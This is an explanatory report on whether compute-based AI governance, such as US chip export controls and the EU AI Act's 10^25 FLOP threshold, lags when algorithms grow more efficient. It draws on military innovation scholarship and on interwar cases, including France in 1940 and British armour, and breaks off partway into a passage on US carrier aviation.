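# Is compute-centred AI strategy slow to adapt when algorithms become more efficient?

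## Compute, efficiency and doctrine: the background

Compute-centred AI strategy is national policy that treats computing power, or "compute", as the main lever over who can build advanced artificial intelligence. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China on this premise, and the European Union puts extra obligations on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, and these savings sometimes take governments by surprise. The question is whether the strategies and laws adapt well when that happens. A government can err by keeping a rule after the facts behind it have changed, and it can err just as much by dropping a sound rule because one cheap model made headlines. Armed forces have faced both dangers whenever a new technology unsettled their ideas about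 how to win, and the extensive scholarship on how they coped offers a way to think about the AI case.

### What compute is and how to count it

"Compute" means both the hardware that runs AI, mainly specialised chips, and the amount of calculation that hardware performs. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the amount of calculation to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, a chip's performance is the car's speed. The amount of calculation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and performance in FLOP per second. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. Nvidia's A100 chip, an example given in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 ×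 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer repeatedly passes data through the model and adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer, which leaves the parameters unchanged. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service may answer hundreds of millions of people, and over time its inference can use far more compute than its training did. Extra inference can also improve a model's performance, for example when a developer has it produce many candidate answers and keeps the best one.

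For training compute there is a handy rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose models, gives the example of a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Training it takes about 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This would take a week on roughly 400 A100 chips at full speed, or on 800 at the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes elsewhere in the same document.

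The rule is approximate, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the carbon emissions from training, puts the true multiplier between 5 and 8 in most cases. Many recent models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only the active parameters count because each token passes through only part of the model. A developer can instead estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method, with an error margin of 30%. That margin is small compared with the growth in compute behind the largest models, which was about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, and they saw little reason to worry about the details.

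Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's compute total must include what developers use to generate private training data, even data they then discard. Developers may leave out failed experiments and, in distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), the training of the stronger model. Much of a distilled model's ability can therefore come from compute that its total excludes.

### Why governments chose compute

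Building a capable model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. A government that wants a say in who builds such models needs some control over at least one of these, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is the easiest to control. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy for almost nothing once it is published. The US government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to control it.

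Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, their owner can refuse to share them, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Large AI systems run on tens of thousands of chips in data centres that draw tens of megawatts of power, which makes them hard, though not impossible, to hide. Only a few companies control the critical steps of production: designing the chips, making the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and fabricating the chips.

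Compute-centred AI strategy assumes that compute has a large effect on a model's ability. The evidence comes from "scaling laws", the finding that a model's prediction errors fall smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters together. Developers have acted on that finding. Sastry and colleagues cite a count in which the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The expense of very large training runs also helps regulators, because a rule aimed at those runs leaves most universities and small firms alone. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives an estimated price of tens of millions of euros for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Supporters of chip controls state this assumption about compute more bluntly. "In the AI race, compute is power," the analyst Craig Singleton says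 in *Secure Line Readout* (2026), a newsletter from the US advocacy group FDD Action.

The case has weaknesses. Compute is measurable in principle, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which compares the rules of three jurisdictions, found that all of them depend on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Sastry and colleagues, who argued for using compute as a lever, also listed progress in algorithms among the things that could make control of compute less effective, so a warning about efficiency was available to governments early on.

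### Chip controls and compute thresholds

Export controls limit who can buy compute. A seller needs a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship certain advanced chips to China, and the controls also cover much of the equipment, memory and design software used to make such chips. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) summarises the stated aims as restricting China's access to advanced chips and its ability to produce them, curtailing the computing and AI applications that depend on them, and keeping the United States ahead. In November 2026, BIS extended the controls to remote access to stop Chinese companies from avoiding them by renting chips in a third country (BIS, 2026).

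A compute threshold places extra legal duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a stated number of FLOP. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The main example is in the EU's AI Act. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with developments such as "algorithmic improvements". The threshold covers only training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold regimes and found none that attaches a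 duty to inference.

Export controls limit a rival's access to advanced chips, while compute thresholds are based on the total computation used to train a model. Neither measures how capable the resulting model is.

### What happens when a model needs less compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. The name is slightly misleading, because better data counts too. A signed opinion piece in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, raises the possibility that most of the improvement comes from data, though it also attributes an important part to methods that save more compute in larger training runs. Cheaper chips lower the price of each FLOP, whereas an efficiency gain lowers the number of FLOP required. This distinction has legal consequences because an efficiency gain can bring a model's FLOP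 total below a regulatory threshold, while a fall in chip prices leaves the total unchanged.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the simplest formal account in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Let *b* be a developer's compute budget and *p* the performance of the best model that budget can buy. Then *p* = *f*(*b*), where *f* represents the state of algorithms at the time. Better algorithms raise *f*(*b*) for every *b*. A given performance then requires a smaller budget, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget yields higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

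Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that building a model with a certain ability takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A large developer has exactly that much compute and a smaller rival has a quarter of it, 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so only the large developer can build the model. Then someone publishes a method that cuts the compute required by a factor of four. The rival can now build the model with the compute it already had. But the large developer can use the method too, so its existing budget now does what 8 × 10^25 FLOP would have done before, and it still has four times as much compute as the rival.

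The access and performance effects matter differently for safety thresholds and chip controls. The model in the example took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the European threshold of 10^25. The rival's version has the same abilities but took only 5 × 10^24, which is below it. If those abilities were dangerous in the first model, they are dangerous in the second, so the access effect is a real problem for a safety law even though the leader has since built something better. Chip controls are partly meant to preserve a lead, and for that purpose the performance effect is somewhat reassuring, because the new method helps everyone else as well as a rival short of chips. To the extent that chip controls aim to deny China particular military or intelligence abilities outright, though, they have the same problem as thresholds.

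This reassuring conclusion also assumes that, as in the example, both developers get the method at once and save the same proportion of compute. In practice, a leader may keep its best methods secret, and some methods save more at large scale than at small, which would widen the gap. The gap could also narrow, since Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. For example, software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and there is little to gain from improving it. If an ability of military or commercial interest has a similar ceiling, a lead in compute is worth little once followers get near it.

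Most efficiency gains arrive in small steps, which regulators can plan for with periodic reviews. An efficiency shock is a visible and unexpected fall in the compute needed for a given ability, large enough to call policy into question. The standard example is the release of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in early 2025. Heim and Koessler, writing before that release, granted that better algorithms would weaken the link between a fixed compute threshold and the risk it stood for, but thought this might happen gradually. After a sudden drop, officials must decide under pressure whether the premise of the policy has failed or only one of its numbers needs updating.

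They may also have to decide on lopsided evidence. When a cheap model matches last year's best, everyone can see it on the day of release. The largest developers can show what they can do with the same method only after training their next models, which takes months. So in the first weeks after a shock, the access effect is probably easier to see than the performance effect, and chip controls are likely to look weaker than they are.

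### Doctrine and doctrinal lag

Doctrine, in the military sense, is an armed force's settled beliefs about how it will fight and what wins. It shapes what officers learn, what the force buys and what its units practise, and partly for that reason it changes slowly. Holley's *Technology and military doctrine*, a collection of essays from the US Air Force's university press, has as an epigraph the claim that poor doctrine causes defeats as often as backward technology does. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, attributes much of the bloodshed of the two world wars to military theorists' failure to turn a vision of future war into workable concepts, and those concepts into doctrine. That may put too much of the blame on theorists, but machine guns and quick-firing artillery had made it much deadlier to attack across open ground well before armies changed their beliefs about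 attacking.

Doctrinal lag is the delay between a change in what works and the matching change in an institution's settled beliefs and rules. This report uses the phrase for convenience; it isn't an established term in military scholarship. In AI policy, the belief would be that compute decides who can build advanced models, and the rules would be the chip controls and the 10^25 threshold. Being slow to change them counts as lag only if what works has changed. If compute still decides who leads, a government that keeps its chip controls after an efficiency shock isn't lagging, and one that scraps them is wrongly changing its rules.

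It is unclear whether the idea carries over to civilian policy. An army may go decades without a major war to test its beliefs, while AI officials can look at new models every few weeks. An army can also rewrite its own manuals, whereas legislatures, allies, courts and companies with a lot of money at stake can delay changes to chip controls and AI laws that the responsible officials already want. A rule that is out of date because of such delays may be weak evidence of what those officials believe, and any test of the military comparison has to take this into account.

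## Why armed forces misjudge new technologies

Officers in peacetime have to decide how to use weapons that nobody has tried in a major war, and they may be preparing for the wrong enemy. Some keep old methods too long, and others adopt new ones too early. Scholars have argued about the causes for more than forty years, and their explanations point to different remedies. If stubborn generals are the problem, outsiders should press harder for change. If the problem is a misleading statistic, pressure won't help until someone changes what the organisation counts. And if forces sometimes change too much, pressure could make things worse.

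### Civilians, generals and the power to change doctrine

The founding work on this subject is Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. Posen argues that large organisations exist to reduce uncertainty, which they do by turning difficult jobs into routines that thousands of people can carry out predictably. A new way of fighting upsets those routines, threatens officers who built their careers on them, and creates a period in which the force has half forgotten the old method but hasn't mastered the new one. Without outside pressure, an armed service will therefore keep refining what it already does.

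In Posen's theory, political leaders usually leave doctrine to the soldiers, but when a rival becomes more threatening they examine it and demand changes if it doesn't suit the state's needs. They lack the technical knowledge to design a replacement, so they rely on "mavericks", officers with unorthodox ideas and little influence inside the service, and give them political support. Posen accepts that a bad defeat can have the same effect. If the theory is right, doctrine should change when threats rise and political leaders pay attention, as British air defence did in the 1930s, and stagnate in quiet years.

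Stephen Rosen disputed most of this in *Winning the Next War* (1991). Rosen argued that mavericks make poor allies because their colleagues don't listen to them. Instead, change comes from respected senior officers who notice that the security environment has shifted and develop what Rosen called a new theory of victory, an account of what the next war will look like and how to win it. *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin 2017), a survey of the field, describes what follows as an ideological struggle inside the service. The reformers have to win that struggle and also create a promotion path, so that young officers who specialise in the new method can rise to high command without abandoning it. Those officers need many years to reach the top, so peacetime change takes about a generation. American carrier aviation is Rosen's best-known example.

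The point about careers has some support. In *Two Lectures*, the historian Murray (2002) counts the US Army's promotion system among the obstacles to change between the world wars, because it did nothing to encourage the talented officers who might have driven that change. But Murray also blames tight budgets and the distance between army posts, which made large exercises difficult, so promotion was at most part of the problem.

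Posen's theory implies that an anxious minister can get results within a few years by finding and backing a maverick. Rosen's implies that the minister should instead be patient and protect reformers who already have standing in the service.

Rosen doubted that the constant feedback a force gets in war would solve this problem. Most wartime learning makes a force better at the job it is already doing, as judged by the measures it already uses. If an air force judges itself by the tonnage of bombs it drops, reports from its crews will help it drop more, but they won't reveal that the targets were the wrong ones. To change strategy, commanders first need a new measure of effectiveness, which consists of a new idea of how operations contribute to victory and new information to show whether they are doing so. They have to develop this during the war, which may end before the change takes effect.

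### What a service can imagine and what it can afford

Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) gives reasons to doubt that the answer is fairly plain once the right people see the danger, as Posen and Rosen both seem to suggest. In Kier's account, politicians set limits on the armed forces, often for domestic political reasons, and the culture of a service then determines which doctrines seem possible within those limits. In 1928 France cut compulsory military service to one year, partly because the French left feared a long-serving professional army as a threat to the republic. French officers assumed that one-year conscripts could not carry out a demanding offensive, so they settled on a defensive doctrine. Kier argues that an army with different beliefs about conscripts could have chosen a different doctrine with the same one-year term.

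If Kier is right, two forces with the same threat and the same money may adopt different doctrines, and civilian intervention may backfire, because officers choose how to respond to the constraints civilians set. The most effective barrier to a change is that nobody in the service considers it. Cultural explanations can account for almost any outcome after the event, so they are convincing only when the researcher can document the beliefs from before the decision. They have nonetheless come to dominate the field, according to Griffin, who credits Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff with identifying three sources of change: senior leaders who reshape a service's culture, an outside shock, and imitation of other professional forces.

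Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) examines which armed forces adopt a new method after one force has demonstrated it. Horowitz argues that adoption depends on how much money the method requires and how much reorganisation it demands. The financial cost includes the price of each unit and depends on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Some forces can reorganise more easily than others, and Horowitz looks for signs of this in how broadly a force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments and how old the organisation is.

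An innovation that is expensive but easy to absorb should favour rich, established powers, while a cheap one that requires thorough reorganisation should favour newcomers, who have less to dismantle. Few countries will adopt a method that requires a lot of both money and reorganisation, as carrier warfare does. The theory is a useful check on the others because a force that fails to adopt a new weapon may have judged it correctly but lacked the money or the ability to reorganise, which looks the same from outside as stubbornness.

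### Failing to learn, to anticipate and to adapt

In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), Eliot Cohen and John Gooch studied military disasters and identified three basic kinds of failure. A force can fail to learn from available experience, as the US Navy did in 1942, when German submarines sank ships along the American coast even though Britain had more than two years of experience to share. It can fail to anticipate, as Israel did before the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973. Or it can fail to adapt to events as they unfold, as at Suvla Bay in 1915, where British troops landed against light opposition but their commanders did not take advantage of it. A force can often survive one such failure. Cohen and Gooch reserved the word "catastrophic" for cases that combined all three, such as France in 1940.

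They were also wary of blaming a single incompetent commander, and traced each failure through the layers of the organisation. The American navy knew a good deal about British anti-submarine methods in 1942, but it lacked an organisation that could put the knowledge to use.

Murray argues that armed forces seldom study the last war, and that when they do, they tend to notice whatever agrees with their existing views. He therefore thinks the historical record mostly contradicts the common saying that generals prepare for the last war. An exception was Hans von Seeckt, the head of the German army after the First World War, who set up 57 committees to study the war. He told them to ask which situations had been new, how well prewar ideas had worked, what guidelines the new weapons required and which problems remained unsolved. Their findings contributed to the doctrine behind Germany's early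 victories in the Second World War. Germany still lost that war, and Murray observes that the Germans had no interest in the strategic lessons of the First World War and repeated nearly every strategic mistake.

### Gartner's dominant indicators

Seeckt's committees had years to think, but a commander in the middle of a war has too many reports and very little time. *Strategic Assessment in War* (Gartner 1999) builds a theory around that difficulty. No organisation can absorb everything it is told, so it settles on a quantitative measure of success, which Gartner calls the dominant indicator, and judges its strategy mainly by that. Officers in this theory are willing to reconsider their strategies, but they can misjudge when to do so because they rely mainly on this indicator.

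They respond mainly to how fast the indicator is changing, and much less to its level. Let *x*(*t*) be the value of the indicator in month *t*. The change that month is

*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − 1)

and officers compare it with the monthly changes they have grown used to. An ordinary change leaves the strategy alone, while an extreme one leads them to reconsider.

Suppose a navy judges itself by the number of merchant ships it loses each month. If it loses 90, 92, 91 and then 93, the losses are dreadful but steady, and the navy keeps its strategy. If it loses 20, 22, 21 and then 45, it holds an urgent review, although 45 is at most half the losses of any month in the first series. This sensitivity to change would explain why a force can persist with a failing strategy for years and then drop it within weeks.

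Gartner tests the idea on two decisions by the same navy. In February 1917 Germany began to sink merchant ships without restriction, and by April monthly losses had more than doubled. The British Admiralty, which had long resisted convoys, adopted them at the end of April. In the Second World War German submarines began to hunt in groups, or "wolf packs", but British naval policy did not change. The pairing is useful because it's hard to explain the 1917 change by stubbornness, or the later lack of change by the seriousness of the threat. The theory can explain both if the indicator jumped in 1917 but not when the wolf packs appeared.

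Different parts of a government may also follow different indicators. After the Tet offensive in Vietnam in early 1968, army officers could cite enormous enemy losses as proof of success, while civilians in Washington, watching American deaths, saw failure. More data on enemy losses or American deaths would not have settled the disagreement.

Indicators of progress in a war can miss a new technology until it is in use. If an enemy is developing a better submarine, the monthly count of sunken ships won't change until the submarine is at sea, and by then there may be little time left to respond. An indicator also affects the behaviour of the people who report it. War on the Rocks' *Are We Winning Yet?* describes a group of historians comparing how the US military measured progress in its wars. It gives the Vietnam body counts as an example of a perverse incentive, because a unit that earns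 credit for dead enemies has a reason to exaggerate.

Vietnam is also the source of two good objections. In *No Sure Victory*, Daddis (2011) rejected the familiar story that the US Army judged its progress by body counts alone, and gave a much more complicated account of how it measured success. When an organisation tracks many measures, a historian can easily pick out a "dominant" one afterwards by choosing whichever changed before the decision. To avoid this circular reasoning, the researcher has to establish from the records which measure was dominant before looking at what the commanders did.

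The other objection comes from Friedman's *Cumulative Dynamics and Strategic Assessment*, a dissertation on American decisions in Iraq, Vietnam and the Indian wars. Friedman argues that the longer commanders go without success, the more optimistic and the less ready to change course we should often expect them to be. Many theories assume the reverse. But some strategies work by accumulation, like felling a tree, where fifty strokes can fail to bring it down without showing that the axe is useless. A commander who is wearing an enemy down may reasonably think that each month without victory has brought it a month closer. He may also be wrong, and the lack of victory so far is consistent with either possibility. Some persistence that looks foolish in hindsight was therefore a reasonable response to ambiguous evidence.

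### When innovation does harm

Most of these theories treat change as the solution. Kendrick Kuo, a political scientist at George Mason University, has studied harmful innovation, a major change in how a force fights that leaves it weaker than before. He set out his theory in a dissertation, *Military Magic*, and in "Dangerous Changes", a 2022 article in *International Security*.

The misjudgement begins when a state takes on more security commitments while its military resources shrink. Senior officers can no longer meet their obligations with existing methods, and a radically new capability seems to offer a way out, so they gamble on it. Because money is tight, they fund it by cutting older capabilities before anyone has shown that the new one works. When war comes, the force finds that it has specialised in something that can't accomplish its missions alone, and is vulnerable without the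 capabilities it gave up. Its combat units then have to recover the older methods under fire.

The squeeze explains why intelligent officers would take such a risk. A service with plenty of money can try the new method and keep the old one as insurance, and a service with modest commitments can meet them without a breakthrough. The danger arises when money is short and commitments are large, and people who want funding for a new weapon have a strong incentive to oversell it to officers in that position. Amara's law, a saying among forecasters, holds that we overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. A service that scraps its old equipment early can suffer from the short-run overestimate even if the enthusiasts turn out to be right in the end.

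Kuo tests the theory on three comparisons: German and British armour between the wars, American naval and air force preparations for strategic bombing before the Korean War, and two reorganisations of US Army divisions in the 1950s and 1960s. The first reorganisation created the "pentomic" division, which had five dispersed battle groups so that it could survive on a nuclear battlefield. The army introduced it in 1957 and gave it up within a few years. This fits Kuo's account of a hard-pressed service adopting a novelty, but an army competing with the air force for money and a nuclear role might have done the same. Andrew Bacevich's *The Pentomic Era* (1986) is the usual starting point for a school that stresses such rivalry between the services. Because the pentomic division never fought a war, the evidence that it was harmful is weaker than it would be for a force that lost battles.

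Even successful innovation can make an armed force worse at what it already does. *Five Costs of Military Innovation*, by Lena Andrews and Julia Macdonald in War on the Rocks, draws on business research about the trade-off between exploring new methods and exploiting existing ones. Loose hierarchies and unusual career rewards help an organisation find new methods but make it less reliable at carrying out the ones it already has. The stakes are higher for an army than for a company, because getting the balance wrong may kill soldiers rather than just lose money.

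The idea of harmful innovation is also easy to abuse. In *Marine Generals*, published in The National Interest, retired Marine generals Jerry McAbee and Mike Hayes used Kuo's article to argue against Force Design 2030, the US Marine Corps' reform plan. They wrote that the Corps had given up about half of the combined-arms capabilities it needed for weapons that would not be available in useful numbers for at least six to eight years. If that is accurate, it resembles Kuo's pattern. But opponents of almost any reform can say that it destroys something valuable for the sake of something unproven, and Kuo's theory supports them only where both the squeeze and the premature stripping are present.

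Testing may distinguish a sensible bet from a reckless one. In *The Innovation Gamble* (2026), Magula asked why forces keep some peacetime innovations and reverse others soon after introducing them. Across eight cases, the changes that lasted came from organisations that had tested the concept rigorously before committing to it, and had kept control of doctrine, equipment and organisation together so that all three changed in step. This finding is more encouraging than Kuo's because a service can choose to run tests even when it can't change its budget. But eight cases are few, and a change that lasts isn't necessarily a good one, since a force could keep a bad doctrine for decades if no war exposed it.

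### "Innovate or lose"

The belief that a force must innovate or lose has serious defenders. The subtitle of Andrew Krepinevich's *The Origins of Victory* (2023) credits disruptive military innovation with determining "the Fates of Great Powers" (reviewed in Overy 2024, *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, Lawfare). How well history supports that claim depends on which cases historians have chosen to study.

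Adam Grissom reviewed research on military innovation in "The Future of Military Innovation Studies" (2006) and found that scholars had mostly studied changes that worked. They tacitly equated innovation with greater effectiveness, so a reform that made a force worse hardly counted as innovation. They also concentrated on change from the top down and neglected what soldiers in the field worked out for themselves.

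Historians' choice of cases can make innovation seem decisive even when it has no effect. Suppose 200 armies go to war. Half have recently changed how they fight and half haven't, and in each half 50 win and 50 lose, so innovation makes no difference. If historians write only about the innovators who won and the traditionalists who lost, because those make the most instructive stories, readers will conclude that armies must innovate or lose. They won't see the 50 innovators who lost or the 50 traditionalists who won.

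The lesson may still be true, but a long list of successful innovators is poor evidence for it. A list of harmful innovations calls for the same caution. Scholars have begun to address this problem. Inkstick's *Unmaking Modern Strategy Part I* reports a 2022 definition by Horowitz and Shira Pindyck that includes failures, because it defines a military innovation as a change *designed* to increase a force's power.

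There are other reasons to doubt that innovators always win. Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues, in a book that The Signal (2025) discussed, that armed forces copy and counter new technology so quickly that the advantage of having it first soon disappears. Old methods also survive much longer than accounts of military revolutions suggest. Tuck (2023), a scholar of strategy at King's College London, points out that the German army of the Second World War, famous for its tanks, used more horses than the British army had in the First World War. Tuck also notes that Posen, whose theory is often read as a complaint about stagnation, thought neither innovation nor stagnation "should be valued a priori".

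### Getting it right quickly

The historian Michael Howard doubted that armed forces could work out the right doctrine in peacetime, however wise they were. In "Military Science in an Age of Peace", a lecture published in 1974, he was tempted to declare that whatever doctrine they were working on was wrong, and that this didn't matter as long as they could get it right quickly when the moment came. The enemy would also start out wrong, so the side that corrected itself sooner would have the advantage. Military thinkers still had to keep peacetime doctrine from being too badly wrong.

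Howard expected armed forces to make mistakes because they get little practice at war. Murray reports that Howard compared them to a surgeon who goes twenty or thirty years without operating on people, prepares by reading books and cutting up rubber dummies, and then returns to work, where poor results would surprise nobody.

The claim shifts attention from how well a force predicts to how quickly it corrects its mistakes, and several things can slow that correction. A force that has disposed of its older capabilities can't return to them quickly. Soldiers' quick fixes in the field may not spread to the wider institution. Griffin describes work by Sergio Catignani on the British army in Afghanistan which suggests that good improvisation at lower levels can reduce the pressure for change higher up. Some forces also go to war so attached to their doctrine that they learn very little from early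 failures. By Murray's account, this was true of the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, whose doctrine had become dogma. They had to learn the same lessons several times, and many airmen died in the process.

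## What the historical cases show

The years between the world wars are good for testing these theories because tanks, carrier aircraft and radar were new or changing fast, the major powers made different choices about them, and the Second World War soon showed which choices were sound. The first four cases below are about armed forces deciding how to fight, and the last is about governments that tried to limit naval power by law.

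### France, 1940

In the 1920s France had a clear lead in tank development, according to *A Clash of Military Cultures*. When Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, the two countries had about the same number of tanks on the western front, a little over 2,400 each by Doughty's count in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*. But Germany had gathered its tanks into ten armoured divisions and used most of them in large groups. France had scattered three armoured divisions, three mechanised divisions and 27 separate tank battalions among eight armies, so its tanks went into battle a few at a time.

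French generals drew their doctrine of "methodical battle" from the costly attacks of the First World War. Units moved between fixed lines on a strict timetable, and defenders would weaken an attack with gunfire before destroying it with a massive counterstroke. Short-service conscripts could manage this, and it suited a strategy of holding out for about two years while France and Britain built up their strength. Because commanders expected battles to move slowly, they saw little need for flexible communications. The army spent only 0.15% of its budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939, according to Small Wars Journal. The doctrine was coherent, but it worked only if French commanders had time to respond to the enemy.

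Several officers proposed something faster. General Estienne called for a simple kind of armoured division in 1922, and General Doumenc asked for large armoured units in 1927. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, published a plan for 100,000 professional soldiers in six divisions built around tanks. Doughty argues that de Gaulle hurt the cause by linking tanks to a professional army. The left, which already distrusted such an army, thought it would make war more likely, so the debate shifted from what massed tanks could do to who should serve. In 1936 General Gamelin, the head of the army, ordered officers to get the High Command's approval before publishing articles or books. An officer whom Murray quotes remembered "a profound silence" that lasted until 1940. Germany's defeat of Poland in September 1939 gave the French eight months' warning, but by then they were no longer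 used to arguing about such evidence in public.

German troops crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, General Lafontaine had two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks available for a counter-attack at seven that evening, while the German foothold was still very weak, but he gave the order nine hours later. A larger counter-attack planned for 14 May never took place. The tank commander wanted nine to twelve hours to refuel, reach the starting position and refuel again, and then needed two hours just to pass the order to his units. British aircrews also failed to destroy the German bridges, and the RAF lost 44 aircraft in 72 sorties on 14 May, according to Byford, an RAF officer. German tanks reached the Channel on 20 May, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

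Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, blames the Allied plan more than doctrine. The Allies had 151 divisions against Germany's 135, but Gamelin was sure the main attack would come through central Belgium and sent the best mobile forces there. In March 1940 he extended the advance into the Netherlands, using an army that an earlier version of the plan had kept in reserve. General Georges, a senior subordinate, warned that the Germans might strike the centre of the French line and that nothing would be left to meet them. Gamelin overruled him, and the Allies prepared no other plan. When the Germans attacked at Sedan, the forces he had sent north were about 240 kilometres away.

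This explains well why France had so few reserves near Sedan. It also makes Gamelin look less foolish than he does in legend, because Germany's original plan did put the main effort in Belgium. But Gamelin's plan doesn't explain why Lafontaine took nine hours to use troops he already had. The French army might have survived if either it had been quicker or the plan had been better.

The French did correct their tactics. General Weygand, who replaced Gamelin on 19 May, had troops turn villages and woods into strongpoints where they could fight on when surrounded. The Germans met much stiffer resistance when they attacked again in early June. The change had taken about three weeks, which is fast for an army, but by then France had lost most of its best divisions in the north.

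### British and German armour, 1919–1942

In *Military Magic*, Kuo argues that the British army's real mistake was to embrace a radical idea about tanks and let its older skills decay. There is also some truth in the traditional story that hidebound generals ignored Britain's brilliant tank theorists. Murray contrasts the stalled careers of the tank advocates J. F. C. Fuller and Percy Hobart with the rapid rise of Heinz Guderian in Germany.

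*The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (Kuo, 2021) describes how the British army shrank from 3.5 million men to 350,000 within two years of the end of the First World War, while the empire it had to police grew to a quarter of the world's land. Fuller and the writer Basil Liddell Hart proposed to solve this problem with forces made up almost entirely of tanks, which would race around the enemy's front and wreck the headquarters and supply lines behind it, with little help from infantry or artillery. Fuller thought one such division would be worth at least four of the existing kind, which appealed to an army short of money.

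In a 1927 exercise, the British army set the world's first fully mechanised brigade against an infantry division and some cavalry in a contest to reach a piece of high ground. The infantry marched overnight and got there first. A similar exercise in 1928 ended in stalemate. In 1934 a larger armoured force had three days to break through an infantry division that had few vehicles and destroy its command and supply centres. The armoured force lost, and the defenders blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns.

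After each of these exercises the enthusiasts had an explanation. Liddell Hart complained that the umpires used flags to represent anti-tank guns, and that flags were cheap and easy to wave whereas real guns were expensive. The Royal Tank Corps blamed the 1934 defeat on the force's commander. Some of the complaints were fair. The general who directed the 1928 manoeuvres admitted that he had designed them to expose the armoured force's weaknesses, and the army couldn't afford the vehicles it wanted to test. But unfair exercises were a reason to run better ones, and the army went ahead without doing so. Its last pre-war design for an armoured division had one infantry battalion, while the wartime standard was eventually four.

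German officers drew on some of the same ideas. The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* recounts that Guderian sought out the latest British writing on tanks. But the German army combined its tanks with motorised infantry, artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns, and kept methods that had worked in 1918. It also considered more radical schemes and dropped them, including a guerrilla "people's war" against invaders, which failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. In 1940 the armoured divisions made up less than a tenth of the German army, and Murray notes that infantry and artillery made the crossing of the Meuse that opened the way for the tanks.

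The two approaches met in North Africa after German forces arrived in Libya in February 1941. The British had more infantry, tanks and artillery at the start of almost every battle, and open desert was the ideal ground for their theory. But they failed twice in the early summer of 1941 to reach the besieged port of Tobruk, relieved it at the end of the year with terrible tank losses, and lost it in June 1942. They failed in almost exactly the way critics between the wars had warned they would. German gunners pushed their anti-tank guns forward, and German tanks lured the British onto them. British artillery and infantry could have found and suppressed those guns, but they were usually in the rear and had hardly trained with the tanks.

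The British began to improve in July 1942, about sixteen months after their first defeats by the Germans. In two defensive battles near El Alamein, they learned to concentrate artillery fire and keep their tanks in position instead of charging. They then retrained for nearly two months. When General Montgomery attacked on 23 October, he used an artillery barrage and an infantry advance with tanks in support, much as a British general would have done in 1918. Montgomery had predicted that the battle would last ten to twelve days and cause 13,000 casualties, and it lasted twelve days and caused 13,110.

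Alamein is not a clean test of Kuo's theory, because Montgomery also had about twice as many tanks as the enemy, who was very short of fuel. The earlier defeats are better evidence, because commanders on both sides, including Rommel, said at the time that British tanks were fighting without the other arms. The comparison with Germany is weaker than it looks, though. The German army was preparing for one big war in Europe while the British had an empire to garrison, so the two armies might have designed different armoured forces even with equal budgets.

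### American aircraft carriers

The US Navy began learning to use aircraft carriers before it had one in operation. Admiral William Sims, who became president of the Naval War College after the First World War, had officers fight imaginary battles with miniature fleets. Players could use aircraft as they liked, within the limits of what experienced aviators said the planes could do. In Murray's account of a game at the end of 1923, one side with five carriers launched 200 aircraft in a strike that damaged the other side's carriers and one of its battleships.

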